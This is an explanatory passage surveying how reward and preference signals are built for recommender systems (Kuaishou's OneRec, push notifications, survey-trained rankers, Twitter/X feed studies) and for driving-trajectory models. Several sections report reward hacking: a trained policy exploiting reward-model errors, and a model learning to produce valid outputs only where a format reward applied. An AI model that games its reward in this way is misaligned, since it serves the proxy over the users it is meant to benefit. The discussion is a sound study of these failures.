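The problem was clearer when the engineers varied which model generated the training candidates. Using the current policy instead of a frozen earlier model raised the predicted reward by 5.61%, but time in the app hardly changed, going from 1.51% to 1.56% above the older system. *OneRec Technical Report* attributes the gap to a poorly defined reward and "slight reward hacking". The policy had become better at finding videos that the reward model rated highly, with little effect on real users.

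The P-Score did better than the single quantity. Adding reinforcement learning with the P-Score as the reward raised time spent by 0.26% on the main app and 0.22% on Kuaishou Lite, a second version of the app, and the number of videos viewed rose too. Combining several behaviours makes it harder to raise the reward by lengthening views alone.

### Recommendations that did not exist

Three tokens with 8,192 values each allow about 550 billion combinations, most of which match no video. The model learned to avoid these during its initial training, but reinforcement learning undid much of that, and the share of its outputs that matched a real video fell below 50%.

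The engineers attribute the problem to training on below-average candidates. When training lowers the probability of one candidate, the probability of other outputs must rise, and most of the increase goes to outputs that were already likely. Other real videos also become less likely, until some are no more likely than combinations that don't correspond to any video.

The engineers responded with a format reward, which reinforces valid outputs. In one version, they applied it to the five most probable of 128 outputs. Validity among those five soon reached 100%, but validity among all 128 rose and then fell, because the model had learned to produce valid outputs only where the reward applied. When the engineers applied the reward to five outputs picked at random instead, overall validity rose to 95% and stayed there. Watch time also rose by 0.30%.

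Without additional filters, OneRec also showed noticeably more videos from content farms than the older system did. These accounts mass-produce clipped and recycled videos in the hope of going viral. The engineers set a target for such videos' share of the feed and multiplied their P-Scores by a factor below one whenever the share exceeded it. This cut exposure to viral content by 9.59% while watch time and time in the app stayed stable.

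The correction worked, but its labels came from a company rule. Users' behaviour had favoured these videos, and Kuaishou overruled it because it thought they might harm the platform. That decision may well be reasonable, but it shows that the P-Score left out something that mattered to the company, which the engineers had to notice themselves.

### How large was the improvement?

In the main A/B test, which ran for a week, OneRec raised time in the app by 0.54% on Kuaishou and 1.24% on Kuaishou Lite. The company considers a change of 0.1% statistically significant. These gains required an extra step in which a reward model selected from the generated videos. Without it, time in the app barely changed (+0.01% and +0.06%), while likes fell by 2.00% and 2.64% and follows by nearly 3%.

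The comparison also favored OneRec because it replaced only the traffic that Kuaishou served from a cache. At busy times, Kuaishou saves computing power by showing users leftover candidates from their earlier requests. The engineers therefore ran a fairer test against the older system with its cache switched off. The gains shrank to 0.20% and 0.55%, and on Kuaishou Lite likes were 1.71% lower than under the older system. So more than half of the original improvement came from fresh recommendations, which the older system could also have provided, though with much more computing power.

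### Learning from live viewers

*OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) describes two weaknesses of the reward model. Generating and scoring extra candidates takes so much compute that only 1% of users could take part, and the policy can exploit the reward model's errors. By then OneRec served a quarter of Kuaishou's traffic, so the engineers had plenty of real user reactions to its recommendations and trained the new version directly on them.

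Raw watch time would favour long videos, so each view is scored against the same user's earlier views of videos of similar length. If someone watches 40 seconds of a one-minute video, and 80% of their earlier views in the same length bucket lasted 40 seconds or less, the view scores 0.8. The buckets are wider for longer videos because long videos are rarer.

Views in the top quarter of each training batch receive an advantage of +1. Views of videos that the user marked "dislike" receive −1, and all others receive 0. Abandoning a video after one second therefore has no effect on this part of training unless the user also marks it "dislike". Because every batch has a top quarter, some views count as positive examples even when all the users are bored.

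Dislikes required another change to the training method. When the model already gives a disliked video's token a low probability, such as 0.001, the standard formula multiplies the update by 1/0.001, or 1,000, even though hardly any probability is left to remove. The engineers replaced the divisor with one minus the probability in such cases, so the multiplier is about 1.

They write that rewards based on user feedback "can avoid the issue of reward hacking", but elsewhere they claim only that such rewards reduce the risk. The weaker claim is right. If a reward model wrongly predicted that people would love a certain kind of video, feedback from live viewers would soon expose the error. But watch time is still a proxy for what viewers prefer, so a video that keeps someone up until two in the morning still earns +1.

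The team's experiments support this. In the first, they trained only on reactions to videos that the older system had chosen. Compared with the original OneRec, watch time on the main app rose by 1.05%, but the number of videos viewed fell by 0.90%, comments by 4.98% and shares by 2.16%. The view-through reward had a similar effect, but this time the feedback was real. When the team also trained on reactions to OneRec's own recommendations, videos viewed rose by 0.72% and comments by 6.39%. The reward was the same in both cases, so the side effects depended heavily on which videos people could react to.

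A second experiment compared live feedback with the old reward model, using the new architecture for both. The figures are changes on the main app relative to the original OneRec:

| Measure | Reward model | Live feedback | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time in app | +0.27% | +0.30% | +0.28% |
| Watch time | +0.54% | +0.61% | +0.12% |
| Videos viewed | +0.51% | +0.65% | +0.65% |
| Likes | +6.55% | +2.44% | +7.01% |
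| Comments | +15.47% | +0.94% | +8.76% |
| Shares | +12.02% | +0.80% | +5.27% |

Each system improved most on what its reward contained. The version with the reward model, which included likes, comments and shares, raised all three sharply. The version with live feedback, which measured mainly watch time, increased time in the app by 0.03 percentage points more. That is well below the 0.1% that Kuaishou treats as significant, whereas the difference in comments is more than 14 points. Kuaishou still deployed the version with live feedback alone, to keep the system simple. In the final test, with a larger model, time in the app rose by 0.47% on Kuaishou and 0.74% on Kuaishou Lite, and likes, comments and shares also rose.

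In one test, OneRec-V2 handled all of a group's requests instead of a quarter. Comments on the main app rose by 29% and likes by 15%. But views of "cold-start" videos, which are new and have little viewing history, fell by 44.7% on the main app and 36.7% on Kuaishou Lite. Cluster density rose by 11.7% and 7.9% respectively, which suggests that recommendations had become more alike. *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* calls this a critical challenge.

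This reward uses no labels from people who post new videos, so nothing in it protects them. Viewers may eventually lose out too if newcomers stop posting, but a one-week test of watch time can't detect that. However, OneRec-V2 changed both the architecture and the reward, so the comparison does not isolate the cause.

### Scoring what happens after a click

Clicks are an even weaker proxy than watch time, because people click before they know what they will get. Kuaishou's push notifications had this problem. Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HGenPush*, report that training on clicks alone leads to clickbait, so they also score what users do after opening a notification. Each video in the session that follows collects points under fixed rules:

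| Behaviour | Points |
|---|---|
| Watches properly, visits the creator's profile or lingers in the comments | +2 each |
| Likes, follows, shares or comments | +1 each |
| Leaves quickly | −2 |
| Presses "dislike" | −5 |
| Reports the video | −10 |

One report outweighs four proper views. That weighting seems sensible, but someone at Kuaishou chose it. As in GRPO, a video's advantage is its score relative to the others in the session, so training can favor a video the user showed no sign of liking. If a user leaves two videos quickly and has no scored reaction to a third, the scores are −2, −2 and 0. The third then has an advantage of about +1.4, and training makes it more likely to be recommended.

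In a live test, adding these scores raised the share of videos that users forwarded by 7.57% and the share they watched to the end by 0.90%. Liang and colleagues report that the complete system increased daily active users by 0.181%. The scoring rules account for only a small part of this increase, since adding them raised the gain from 0.126% to 0.153%.

The rules apply only to sessions that begin with a click. People who ignore the notifications because they find them irritating, or who turn them off, produce no session and therefore no score. The reward separates satisfying clicks from disappointing ones, but it doesn't reflect whether a person would have preferred not to be notified.

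### When everyone gets the same recommendations

The loss of new videos in OneRec-V2 has no established cause, but a smaller experiment shows how a personalised reward can make recommendations less personal. In *What Gets Hacked in a Collaborative Reward for LLM Recommenders*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a language model to predict purchases of beauty products on Amazon. They then trained it with GRPO, taking the reward from a collaborative-filtering model, which uses the histories of many shoppers to predict what a person will want.

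Before reinforcement learning, the model's first recommendations to 15,750 test users covered 1,317 different products. Afterwards, they covered 837. Accuracy barely changed. The product that the user bought next appeared in the top ten 8.51% of the time before and 8.43% after, so an engineer who checked only accuracy would have missed the drop in variety.

The average also concealed a drop in accuracy, from 3.46% to 3.15%, among users whose next purchase was a moderately popular product. For sports equipment, the collapse was worse, from 840 products to 169, and overall accuracy fell too, from 4.73% to 4.18%.

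The reward model itself was not to blame for a lack of variety. When it ranked the beauty products directly, its first choices covered 3,407 of them. Li and colleagues therefore split each score into two parts:

r(u,i) = m(i) + ε(u,i).

Here m(i) is the average score of product i across all users, and ε(u,i) is how far user u's score differs from that average. Suppose a popular shampoo averages 5.0 and a beard oil averages 2.0. A man with a beard might have scores of 4.6 for the shampoo and 3.5 for the oil. The shampoo gets the higher raw reward, although he likes it less than most people do and likes the oil much more than they do.

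Training only on m(i), the part of the score shared by all users, left just 32 different products in first place. Training only on ε(u,i), the personal part, raised the number to 1,830, more than before reinforcement learning. The shared part clearly contributes to the collapse, plausibly because it pushes the policy towards the same products for every user, so its effects add up, while the personal parts push in different directions.

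To fix this, the researchers estimated each product's average score from 4,000 shopping histories before training, then subtracted it from the reward during training, a step they call centring. They also divided the result by the product's standard deviation so that products with widely varying scores don't dominate. This raised the number of products slightly further for beauty and from 699 to 1,652 for sports equipment.

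Centring reduced accuracy from 8.43% to 8.13% for beauty products. It raised accuracy from 4.18% to 4.33% for sports equipment, but this was still below the starting point. The better choice depends on whether a shop values variety enough to accept slightly more misses, which cannot be determined from the reward model.

Making the KL penalty ten times stronger hardly helped, leaving 847 products instead of 837, so keeping the policy closer to the reference model does not replace correcting the reward. A much simpler reward, based on whether the model named the product the user bought and how highly it ranked its wrong guesses, beat the sophisticated one on this dataset in both accuracy (8.76%) and number of products (1,659).

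These experiments used recorded purchases, so they don't show how shoppers would respond to the more varied lists. They do suggest checking how a video's general appeal affects its percentile score in OneRec-V2. That score corrects for the video's length and the user's habits, but not for general appeal, which centring removes.

### One choice against many

DPO learns from pairs of preferred and rejected outputs, but feeds and shops rarely record such pairs. They record a few items that someone liked and thousands that the person ignored or never saw. Making a pair from one liked item and one of the others discards most of this information.

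The extension to more items is easiest to see if each item has a weight

w(e) = (π(e|x)/ρ(e|x))^β,

which grows as training makes the item more likely than it was under the reference model. Ordinary DPO then minimises −log[w(a)/(w(a) + w(b))] for a chosen item a and a rejected item b. S-DPO, which Chen, Tan and colleagues introduced in 2024, puts many rejected items in the denominator:

loss = −log[ w(a) / (w(a) + w(b₁) + … + w(bₙ)) ].

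The chosen item now has to beat all the others at once.

A user who liked several items is harder to model, because we don't know how the user would rank them. The standard model of rankings, Plackett–Luce, fills the list from the top, picking each item from those left with a probability proportional to its weight. Finding the probability that all the liked items come first requires adding up the probabilities of every possible order of those items, and ten items can be ordered in over 3.6 million ways.

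Zhu, Steck and colleagues (2026) avoid this in *Mult-DPO* by treating each liked item as a separate draw from the full set. Up to a constant, the loss is the sum of −log[w(e)/W] over the liked items, where w(e) is the weight of item e and W is the total weight of all candidates. They prove that this loss is never smaller than the exact one and exceeds it by at most (k − 1) · log(1 + A/B), where k is the number of liked items, A is their total weight and B is the total weight of the rest.

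If two liked items and two others all have a weight of 1, the exact probability that the liked ones come first is 2/4 × 1/3 = 1/6. The approximation gives 2 × (1/4)² = 1/8. The losses are 1.79 and 2.08, a gap of 0.29, which is within the limit of 0.69.

Zhu and colleagues tested the methods on book recommendations from Goodreads, using a small language model. On a measure of how highly the right books ranked in the top five, where 1 is perfect, Mult-DPO scored 0.095, S-DPO 0.076 and ordinary DPO 0.039. Two methods that only imitated past choices scored 0.078 and 0.082, so ordinary DPO did much worse than imitation and S-DPO did no better. On film ratings from MovieLens, using the same language model, Mult-DPO and the better imitation method were nearly tied, though Mult-DPO did better further down the list.

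All these losses are computed as if the labels were accurate preferences. In the film experiment, the liked films were ones the user had rated five out of five, which is a stated preference. But the "rejected" films were chosen at random from those the user had not rated and may never have heard of, so the pairs don't record comparisons that anyone made.

Harder negatives can make this worse, because an item that a good model favours is also one the user might well have enjoyed. Still, the gap in the formula shrinks when the rejected items have more weight, and drawing negatives that the current model favoured improved the results in the book experiment. Using more of the feedback people gave explicitly seems safer. When the researchers sorted films into four levels based on the ratings, instead of just liked and rejected, the score rose by about 12%.

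### Preferences measured in revenue

Some papers describe a system's training in terms of preferences, then report its success in financial terms. *Reinforced Preference Optimization for Reasoning-Augmented Recommendations* (2026) describes RPORec, in which a language model reasons in writing about a user's history before a second model picks an item. The language model's reward depends on how highly the second model ranks the item the user chose next. The reward also includes points for following the required format and for concise, focused reasoning.

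The researchers tested RPORec in a large advertising system for seven days, covering about 40 million users and 2.1 billion ad showings. They stored the language model's written reasoning and gave it to the existing ranking model as extra information about each user. Revenue rose by 1.348%, and a measure called advertiser value by 1.058%.

These gains are substantial for such a large business, but they measure what the platform and its advertisers earned. The training reward came from users' next choices, and the live results don't measure whether people found the ads more useful. Revenue could have risen because the ads were better matched to users or because they were harder to resist.

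When Kuaishou applied OneRec to local services, total sales value rose by 21.01%, orders by 17.89% and new buyers by 23.02%, and the company then used it for all local-services traffic. Spending money is arguably better evidence of wanting something than letting a video run. But sales figures record only the purchase, so one that the buyer regrets a week later counts as much as one the buyer would make again.

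## Do recommenders improve when users are asked what satisfied them?

Surveys can separate choices people are glad they made from choices they regret, but they are worth interrupting users for only if the answers differ from what behaviour already suggests. Two studies of Twitter (now X) found large differences, especially over politics.

### What people engage with and what they want

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of 806 American Twitter users recruited in February 2023. A browser extension recorded the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based algorithm would have shown each person. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed, which separates the algorithm's effect from the user's choice of whom to follow. Participants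 then read all the tweets in random order and answered questions about each, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it. The researchers preregistered their hypotheses and analysis plan.

The table shows how the algorithm's selection differed from the chronological one, in standard deviations of the chronological tweets:

| Participants' judgement | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
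| Anger expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Hostility towards a political out-group | +0.24 |
| Feelings about the other political side after reading | −0.17 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

Twitter's own randomised experiments had shown that the engagement-based feed kept people on the platform longer, which made it clearly the better feed by revealed preference. Users' stated preferences favoured it only barely overall, and went against it for political tweets.

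In an exploratory analysis, Milli and colleagues built a third feed by scoring each tweet 1 if the participant wanted to see tweets like it, 0 if indifferent and −1 if not, then taking the top ten of the roughly twenty available. These feeds were less angry, less partisan and less hostile than Twitter's. But nearly all the drop in partisanship came from showing fewer tweets by the other political side, and hostility fell because the feeds contained fewer attacks on the participant's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common. When the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without such hostility, instead of at random, hostility fell sharply and participants saw no more tweets from their own side than before.

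Nobody used the re-ranked feeds, so their effect on people over time is unknown. About half the available tweets had already been through Twitter's engagement ranking. With a larger pool, readers might have picked more civil posts from the other side.

A later study asked about values instead of individual posts. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, collected the feeds of 715 American X users in September and October 2024. Participants reported their own values in a questionnaire based on Schwartz's theory of basic human values, which lists 19, such as tradition, caring and security. A language model trained on human annotations identified the values expressed in posts. The researchers then estimated how much expressing each value raised or lowered the chance that a post from an account the user followed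 would appear in the algorithmic "For You" feed.

They compared the results with each person's own ranking of the values. A correlation of 1 means the same order, −1 the reverse order and 0 no relation. Posts from followed accounts had an average correlation of 0.30 with users' values, with no difference between the parties. For the posts the algorithm promoted, the correlation was −0.15. The results by party were:

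| Posts | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Promoted by the algorithm | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| Liked by the user | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Reposted by the user | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Replied to by the user | −0.07 | 0.06 |

In a replication, the figure for promoted posts was −0.20 for Democrats and slightly positive, at 0.04, for Republicans.

Stanford's summary of the study, *How 'For You' feeds amplify outrage*, claims that users engage more with content they disagree with. The table doesn't support that for likes and reposts, which fit people's values fairly well. Epstein and colleagues suspect replies instead, because people often reply to argue. Replies made up only 6.8% of engagement, but X's published code gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. At that weight, a 4% chance of a reply counts for more than a like that is certain. If Democrats argue with posts they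 dislike, the algorithm will show them more of those posts.

This explanation is plausible but thinly supported. The researchers had value labels for 961 engagement events from 149 people, so if 6.8% of those events were replies, the finding rests on about 65 replies. They say the mechanism still needs a causal test. The feed has also changed since the study. Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, agreed that angry replies had been the largest cause of "ragebait", according to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds*. Bier said that X had recently multiplied the reply prediction by 15 for friends' posts, and that this cut ragebait by an order of magnitude.

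Platforms could instead rank posts by the values people say they hold. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), users set a weight for each of Schwartz's values, and an algorithm used the weights to re-rank their feeds. In experiments with 141 and 250 people, the re-ranked feeds matched users' values and differed substantially from engagement-based ones. Epstein told 404 Media that such feeds could become "value echo chambers", much as the re-ranked Twitter feeds showed people less of the other side.

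### Training on a one-question survey

Engineers at Kuaishou, the company behind OneRec, have trained a live ranking model on survey answers. Li, He and colleagues (2026) call the method EASQ in *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation*. A small panel below a playing video shows the question "Are you satisfied with this video?" The user can tap "Satisfied", "Dissatisfied" or "Uncertain" without leaving the video.

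The panel appears on about 0.5% of views, and users respond to fewer than 2% of the panels, which gives fewer than 100 answers per million views. If the engineers mixed these answers with the behavioural data, there would be too few of them to have much influence.

They therefore gave the survey its own parameters. The main part of the model, the backbone, converts information about the user and the video into a list of numbers, h. Alongside it, low-rank adaptation (LoRA) uses two narrow matrices to compute a small correction to h. A full matrix linking 1,000 inputs to 1,000 outputs has a million adjustable numbers, whereas a correction of rank 8 has 16,000, so it can be trained on far fewer survey answers.

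Two branches then receive h plus the correction. The main branch learns to score videos in the order that users' behaviour suggests, and the questionnaire branch learns to score satisfying videos above dissatisfying ones. The correction stays fixed while the main branch learns from behaviour, and the backbone stays fixed while the questionnaire branch learns from answers, so each branch can use what the other has learned without overwriting it.

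Only the main branch ranks the videos users see, so the engineers use DPO to transfer the survey preferences to it. Suppose a user was satisfied with video a and dissatisfied with video b. If y is the main branch's score and s the questionnaire branch's, the loss can be written as

loss = −log σ( β [ log(y(a)/y(b)) − log(s(a)/s(b)) ] ), with β = 0.1.

In ordinary DPO, the second logarithm comes from a frozen earlier version of the main model. The engineers rejected this because their model trains continuously, so a frozen copy would soon be out of date. They use the questionnaire branch as the reference instead, which also keeps learning, though not from this loss.

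With this change, the loss trains the main model to separate the two videos more widely than the questionnaire branch does. In ordinary DPO, the comparison is with the main model's own earlier scores. If the questionnaire branch scores a four times as high as b, the loss is 0.76 when the main model scores them equally, 0.69 when it matches the four-to-one ratio, and 0.63 when its ratio is sixteen to one.

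The questionnaire branch has little influence on this process, however. The size of each update is proportional to one minus the σ term. When the main model scores a and b equally, this value is 0.53 if the questionnaire branch correctly favours a by four to one, and 0.47 if it wrongly favours b by the same ratio. In both cases the user's answer sets the direction of the update, which is only about 15% larger when the branch agrees with that answer.

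The reference normally keeps the model close to its earlier behaviour, while the labels add new information. Here both come from the survey, so only the separate loss on clicks, watch time and other user behaviour limits how far the rankings can change. Consistent with this, giving the DPO loss more weight improved the rankings up to a point and then made them worse.

In offline tests, EASQ beat the strongest rival methods, which used the same survey answers, by about 3% on average at ranking videos in line with those answers. Removing any component hurt performance, and removing LoRA hurt it most. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from giving the answers their own parameters, though DPO also helps.

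### The live results

The engineers compared EASQ with the existing production model for seven days, using 5.1% of traffic, in two parts of the platform:

| Measure | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 |
|---|---|---|
| "Satisfied" answers | +0.929% | +0.531% |
| "Dissatisfied" answers | −0.652% | −1.129% |
| Watch time | +0.563% | +0.456% |
| Time in app | +0.401% | +0.344% |
| Videos viewed | +0.634% | +0.840% |
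| Videos forwarded | +2.177% | +2.052% |
| Seven-day retention measure | +0.042% | +0.043% |

Satisfaction rose and dissatisfaction fell in both, but the changes were small. If 600 of every 1,000 respondents had been satisfied before, a rise of 0.929% would add about six. The number of videos viewed rose at least as much as watch time, so the model didn't gain watch time by making each view longer, which is how the first version of OneRec gained it.

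EASQ also added parameters that the production model lacked, so the test does not isolate the survey's contribution. Satisfaction and engagement both rose, so the results don't show whether Kuaishou would release a change that raised satisfaction but lowered watch time. Li and colleagues interpret the extra watch time as a sign of "sustained user value", although they had introduced the survey because watch time is a noisy and biased measure of satisfaction.

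Kuaishou has since tried to get closer to satisfaction without collecting more answers. Shao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty as Remedy*, have the ranking model predict a mean score μ and a variance v for each video. The probability that video a should rank above b is then

Φ( (μ(a) − μ(b)) / √(v(a) + v(b)) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the means differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the probability is 84%. If each variance is 2, it is 69%. Training pushes the variance up for videos on which the behavioural predictions conflict, such as one that a user will probably watch for a long time but not like. It then gives more weight to pairs containing such videos.

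Shao and colleagues report that this method improved on EASQ in live tests and brought rankings closer to survey answers. But conflict between proxies doesn't reveal the errors they share. If a video of a quarrel attracts clicks, long views and comments, the signals agree, and the method gives the pair little weight even if viewers later regret watching.

### Who answers, and about which videos

EASQ's question appears only after a user has watched seven seconds of a video or half of it. The engineers wanted answers based on a meaningful viewing experience, but the rule excludes anyone who leaves sooner, and those viewers are often the least satisfied. If a video's misleading cover image makes people click and then leave after three seconds, the video never gets a "Dissatisfied" label, so the model has to learn about it from behaviour alone.

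Researchers at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, instead showed surveys at random after recommended videos, including those the user had skipped (Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026, *Retentive Relevance*). To correct for differences in who responds, they estimated each user's probability of answering from age group, region and activity, then gave more weight to answers from users who are less likely to respond. If active users answer 4% of surveys and occasional users 1%, each answer from an occasional user counts four times as much. EASQ's loss weights every pair of answers equally.

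Weighting corrects only for differences the platform can observe. Two users of the same age, region and activity level may differ in how much surveys annoy them, and if one always dismisses the survey, weighting can't recover that user's opinion. This also affects the evaluation of EASQ, because the satisfaction results come from the same question as the training labels. They show improvement only for the kind of people who answer that question.

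Li and colleagues compared users' answers with their behaviour and found that people liked, watched and otherwise engaged more than usual with videos they called satisfying, and less with those they called dissatisfying. This suggests people don't answer at random. However, the answers are most valuable where they contradict behaviour, and an average correlation can't show whether they are right in those cases.

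### Satisfied now or glad later

The panel also appears while the video is still playing, too early for the user with the leaking tap to know whether the repair will hold. The engineers chose this timing because they wanted to measure immediate experience, not long-term interests or values.

People can enjoy one recommendation more at the time but judge another better on reflection. In an experiment in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, people were more likely to choose recommendations based on what they actually wanted than those based on what they ideally wanted, and enjoyed them more. But with recommendations based on their actual wants, they felt their time was less well spent and were less willing to pay for the service or use it again. Asking people during playback how satisfied they are could well measure their enjoyment but miss their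 later judgement.

Bakhshi and colleagues compared three questions in 18 countries, with about 59,000 to 76,000 responses to each. The first asked whether a video was worth the user's time, the second how well it matched their interests, and the third how likely they were to return to the platform for more posts like it. Answers to the third correlated with answers to the other two at 0.63 and 0.58, so the questions overlapped but were not interchangeable. The third best predicted whether users came back the next day, and ranking with it improved retention and engagement in a 14-day test.

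Predicting retention is useful to a platform, but it changes the purpose of the survey. The answer looks like a stated preference but is a forecast of behaviour, so a user who keeps opening an app against their better judgement could truthfully answer "very likely".

### What other platforms have disclosed

Most public information about these practices comes from a workshop of 18 experts from industry and academia, representing seven major platforms. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports that five of the seven already used surveys about individual posts or videos. Platforms train a model on the few answers they get, then use its predictions for everyone. On one platform, the predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with actual answers, so they explained only about 4% of the variation.

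The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Bringing Better Feeds to Life*, a later commentary on platform design, calls the use of surveys in recommendation "far from pervasive". It cites the cost of designing surveys, noisy answers and the risk of annoying users. Both accounts can be true, because companies that sent experts to a workshop on the subject were probably more interested in it than most.

Platforms have considerable control over survey results because they choose the wording, so the labels partly reflect the choices of the team that wrote the questions. Workshop participants found that "Do you like this post?" and "Is this post good for the world?" often drew quite different answers. On five-point scales most people chose 4 or 5, so YouTube tried a scale that ran from "not good" through three kinds of "good" to "absolutely outstanding". Cunningham and colleagues point out that a company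 can search for an innocuous question whose answers justify a controversial change.

*Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) reports that Meta asks a random sample of viewers how well a video matches their interests. Judged by their answers, only 48.3% of the videos that Meta's earlier rules flagged as a match really were one. A small model trained on the answers, using the main system's predictions of viewers' behaviour as inputs, raised this to 63.2%. It also found 66.1% of the true matches, up from 45.4%.

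Meta then gave a modest boost to videos with high predicted interest and demoted those with low predicted interest. In a test on more than ten million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ones fell by 6.84%, and total engagement rose by 5.2%. Satisfaction and engagement also improved together at Kuaishou. Meta's gains are much larger than EASQ's, but the companies used different questions and started from different systems.

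Buttons such as "show less" also let users state a preference at any time without a survey, but on most platforms only a few per cent of people use such controls. Use depends heavily on defaults. Cunningham and colleagues cite an internal Meta document on a setting that hides the number of likes. When it was off by default, 0.72% of people turned it on, and when it was on by default, 35% left it on. Even rare negative feedback can be informative. In a 2022 Facebook analysis, a model that predicted dislikes raised ratings of whether posts were worth users' time by 3.3% and cut viral inflammatory content by 8–10%.

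Other signals rate the content itself, such as scores for clickbait or sensationalism, and their effects can reverse over time. When Facebook removed many of these scores from the ranking for a random group of users, the group saw about 0.4% more posts after a month but was less active than other users after two years. YouTube demoted "trashy" videos and lost 0.5% of watch time in the first three weeks, but by three months watch time had recovered and was growing. The Knight-Georgetown Institute reports that most platforms run no comparison longer than a business quarter. EASQ's seven-day test and the 14-day test of Meta's return question were too short to reveal such a reversal.

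## What makes one driving trajectory preferable to another?

Few passengers could say which of a dozen ways around a parked van was best, and nobody asks nearby cyclists which they prefer. Engineers who train driving models therefore get their labels from recordings of human drivers, other models, safety formulas or examples of a particular driving style.

The outputs being compared are trajectories, the positions a vehicle will pass through over the next few seconds. A motion model generates them from a map, the traffic lights and the recent movements of nearby road users. MotionLM, developed at the robotaxi company Waymo, builds a path from tokens, much as OneRec builds the name of a video. Each token stands for a small change in motion. Repeated sampling produces different futures for the same moment, such as waiting behind a cyclist, passing with a wide gap or squeezing past.

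Ranking a car's possible paths gives preference pairs, but the car can follow only one path, so the labels for the others have to come from predicting or judging what would have happened if it had taken them.

### Closeness to recorded driving

The simplest label marks the path closer to what a human driver did as better. The usual measure is average displacement error, the distance between the predicted and the reference position, averaged over the T moments of the path:

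ADE = (1/T) · Σ ‖p(t) − q(t)‖.

If a predicted path is 1 metre off after one second, 2 after two seconds and 3 after three, its average error is 2 metres, whatever the direction of the deviation. Shang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *DriveDPO*, point out that this average is a poor guide to danger. A car that stops 2 metres short of where the human stopped is probably safe, while one that stops 2 metres further on may hit the vehicle in front.

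*Direct Post-Training Preference Alignment for Multi-Agent Motion Generation Models Using Implicit Feedback* (Tian and Goel, 2025) uses a richer measure of closeness to recorded driving. Tian and Goel trained a small version of MotionLM to simulate traffic with up to 128 road users. The model controls every road user in the simulated scene and does not steer a real car. For each recorded scene, they generated 64 simulations and paired the 16 closest to the recording with the 16 farthest from it.

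The measure describes each road user at each moment by five features: whether it has collided, its distance from the road edge, its clearance from others, its control effort and its speed. Optimal transport then matches simulated moments with recorded ones to minimize the total difference between them, with collisions weighted ten times as heavily as speed. The matching ignores the order of the moments, so a car that brakes a second late can still count as close to the recording.

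Training on these pairs raised a standard realism score from 0.721 to 0.739. When Tian and Goel ranked the simulations by displacement error instead, the best simulated paths came slightly closer to the recorded ones, but realism fell to 0.714. Ranking pairs only by progress or only by comfort also made the model less realistic than it was before fine-tuning. But the realism score uses the same features as the labels, so some of the gain may come from testing the model on the definition of closeness it learned.

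Automatic labels are appealing because human labeling is slow. In a small trial, people took 0.7 seconds to rank a pair of simulations with one road user and 42 seconds to rank a pair with 80. Tian and Goel estimate that one person would need 633 days to label their training set.

An even simpler method treats every recorded drive as chosen and every simulation as rejected. It left realism at 0.720, and a further experiment suggests why. A model trained to tell recordings from simulations had learned to treat smoothness as a sign of human driving. It gave an 88% chance of being preferred to a simulation in which vehicles got stuck on the road, but only 19% to a more human-like one with slight zigzags. This shortcut isn't available when both members of a pair come from the same model.

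### Paths that people rate

A recorded drive shows one acceptable path, but there may be several. Waymo's End-to-End Driving Dataset therefore includes three paths per scene, which people rated from 0 to 10. A model's path receives a rater score based on which one it matches, with some tolerance around each. Displacement error on this dataset measures only the distance from the top-rated path.

Suppose raters give 9 to passing a cyclist with a wide gap, 8 to waiting behind and 2 to squeezing past. A model that squeezes past may average only 1 metre from the top-rated path, while one that waits may average 10 metres. Squeezing past then has the lower displacement error despite its much lower rater score. The two measures can also differ harmlessly, since moving from the edge of the tolerated zone to its centre reduces the error without changing the score.

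*VL-DPO* (Xu, Jerfel and colleagues, 2026), a paper with several Waymo co-authors, used this dataset to test whether a vision-language model, which takes both images and text, can replace human labellers. For each scene, MotionLM proposed 12 paths. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro received recent camera images, the car's speed and route, and an overhead view of each path. It was told to describe the scene, identify the important objects, predict their movements, list the risks and only then pick a path. DPO then trained on 11 pairs, each made up of the chosen path and one of the rejected paths.

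The results for 479 test scenes separate the contribution of DPO from that of imitation:

| Training | Average rater score | Displacement error |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond pretraining | 7.08 | 3.20 m |
| DPO on Gemini's picks | 7.37 | 3.79 m |
| Imitation of the top-rated path | 7.86 | 3.08 m |
| Imitation and DPO on human ratings | 7.98 | 2.67 m |
| Imitation and DPO on Gemini's picks | 8.07 | 2.88 m |

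Imitating the path that people rated highest added 0.78 points, and DPO added another 0.21, so imitation accounted for about four fifths of the improvement. The paper's headline gain of 11.94%, which uses the rater score of the most central path, includes both steps. DPO's gain over imitation alone was 4.07%.

The evidence that Gemini's preferences match the raters' is weak. The paths Gemini picked had an average rater score of 7.30, compared with 7.23 for those MotionLM ranked most likely. Xu and colleagues attribute the small gap to the tolerance built into the score, and Gemini's picks did have a clearly lower displacement error. They also suggest that Gemini's labels gave better results than the human ones because Gemini supplied up to 11 comparisons per scene and people only three. That seems likely, so the test doesn't show that Gemini is better than people at evaluating driving.

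In one example, a jaywalking pedestrian has almost finished crossing. The untuned model holds back, while the tuned one drives on more readily, closer to the human-annotated path. Most drivers would probably do the same, but the label reflects a rater's opinion of the manoeuvre and doesn't capture how it feels to the pedestrian.

### Safe paths that also look human

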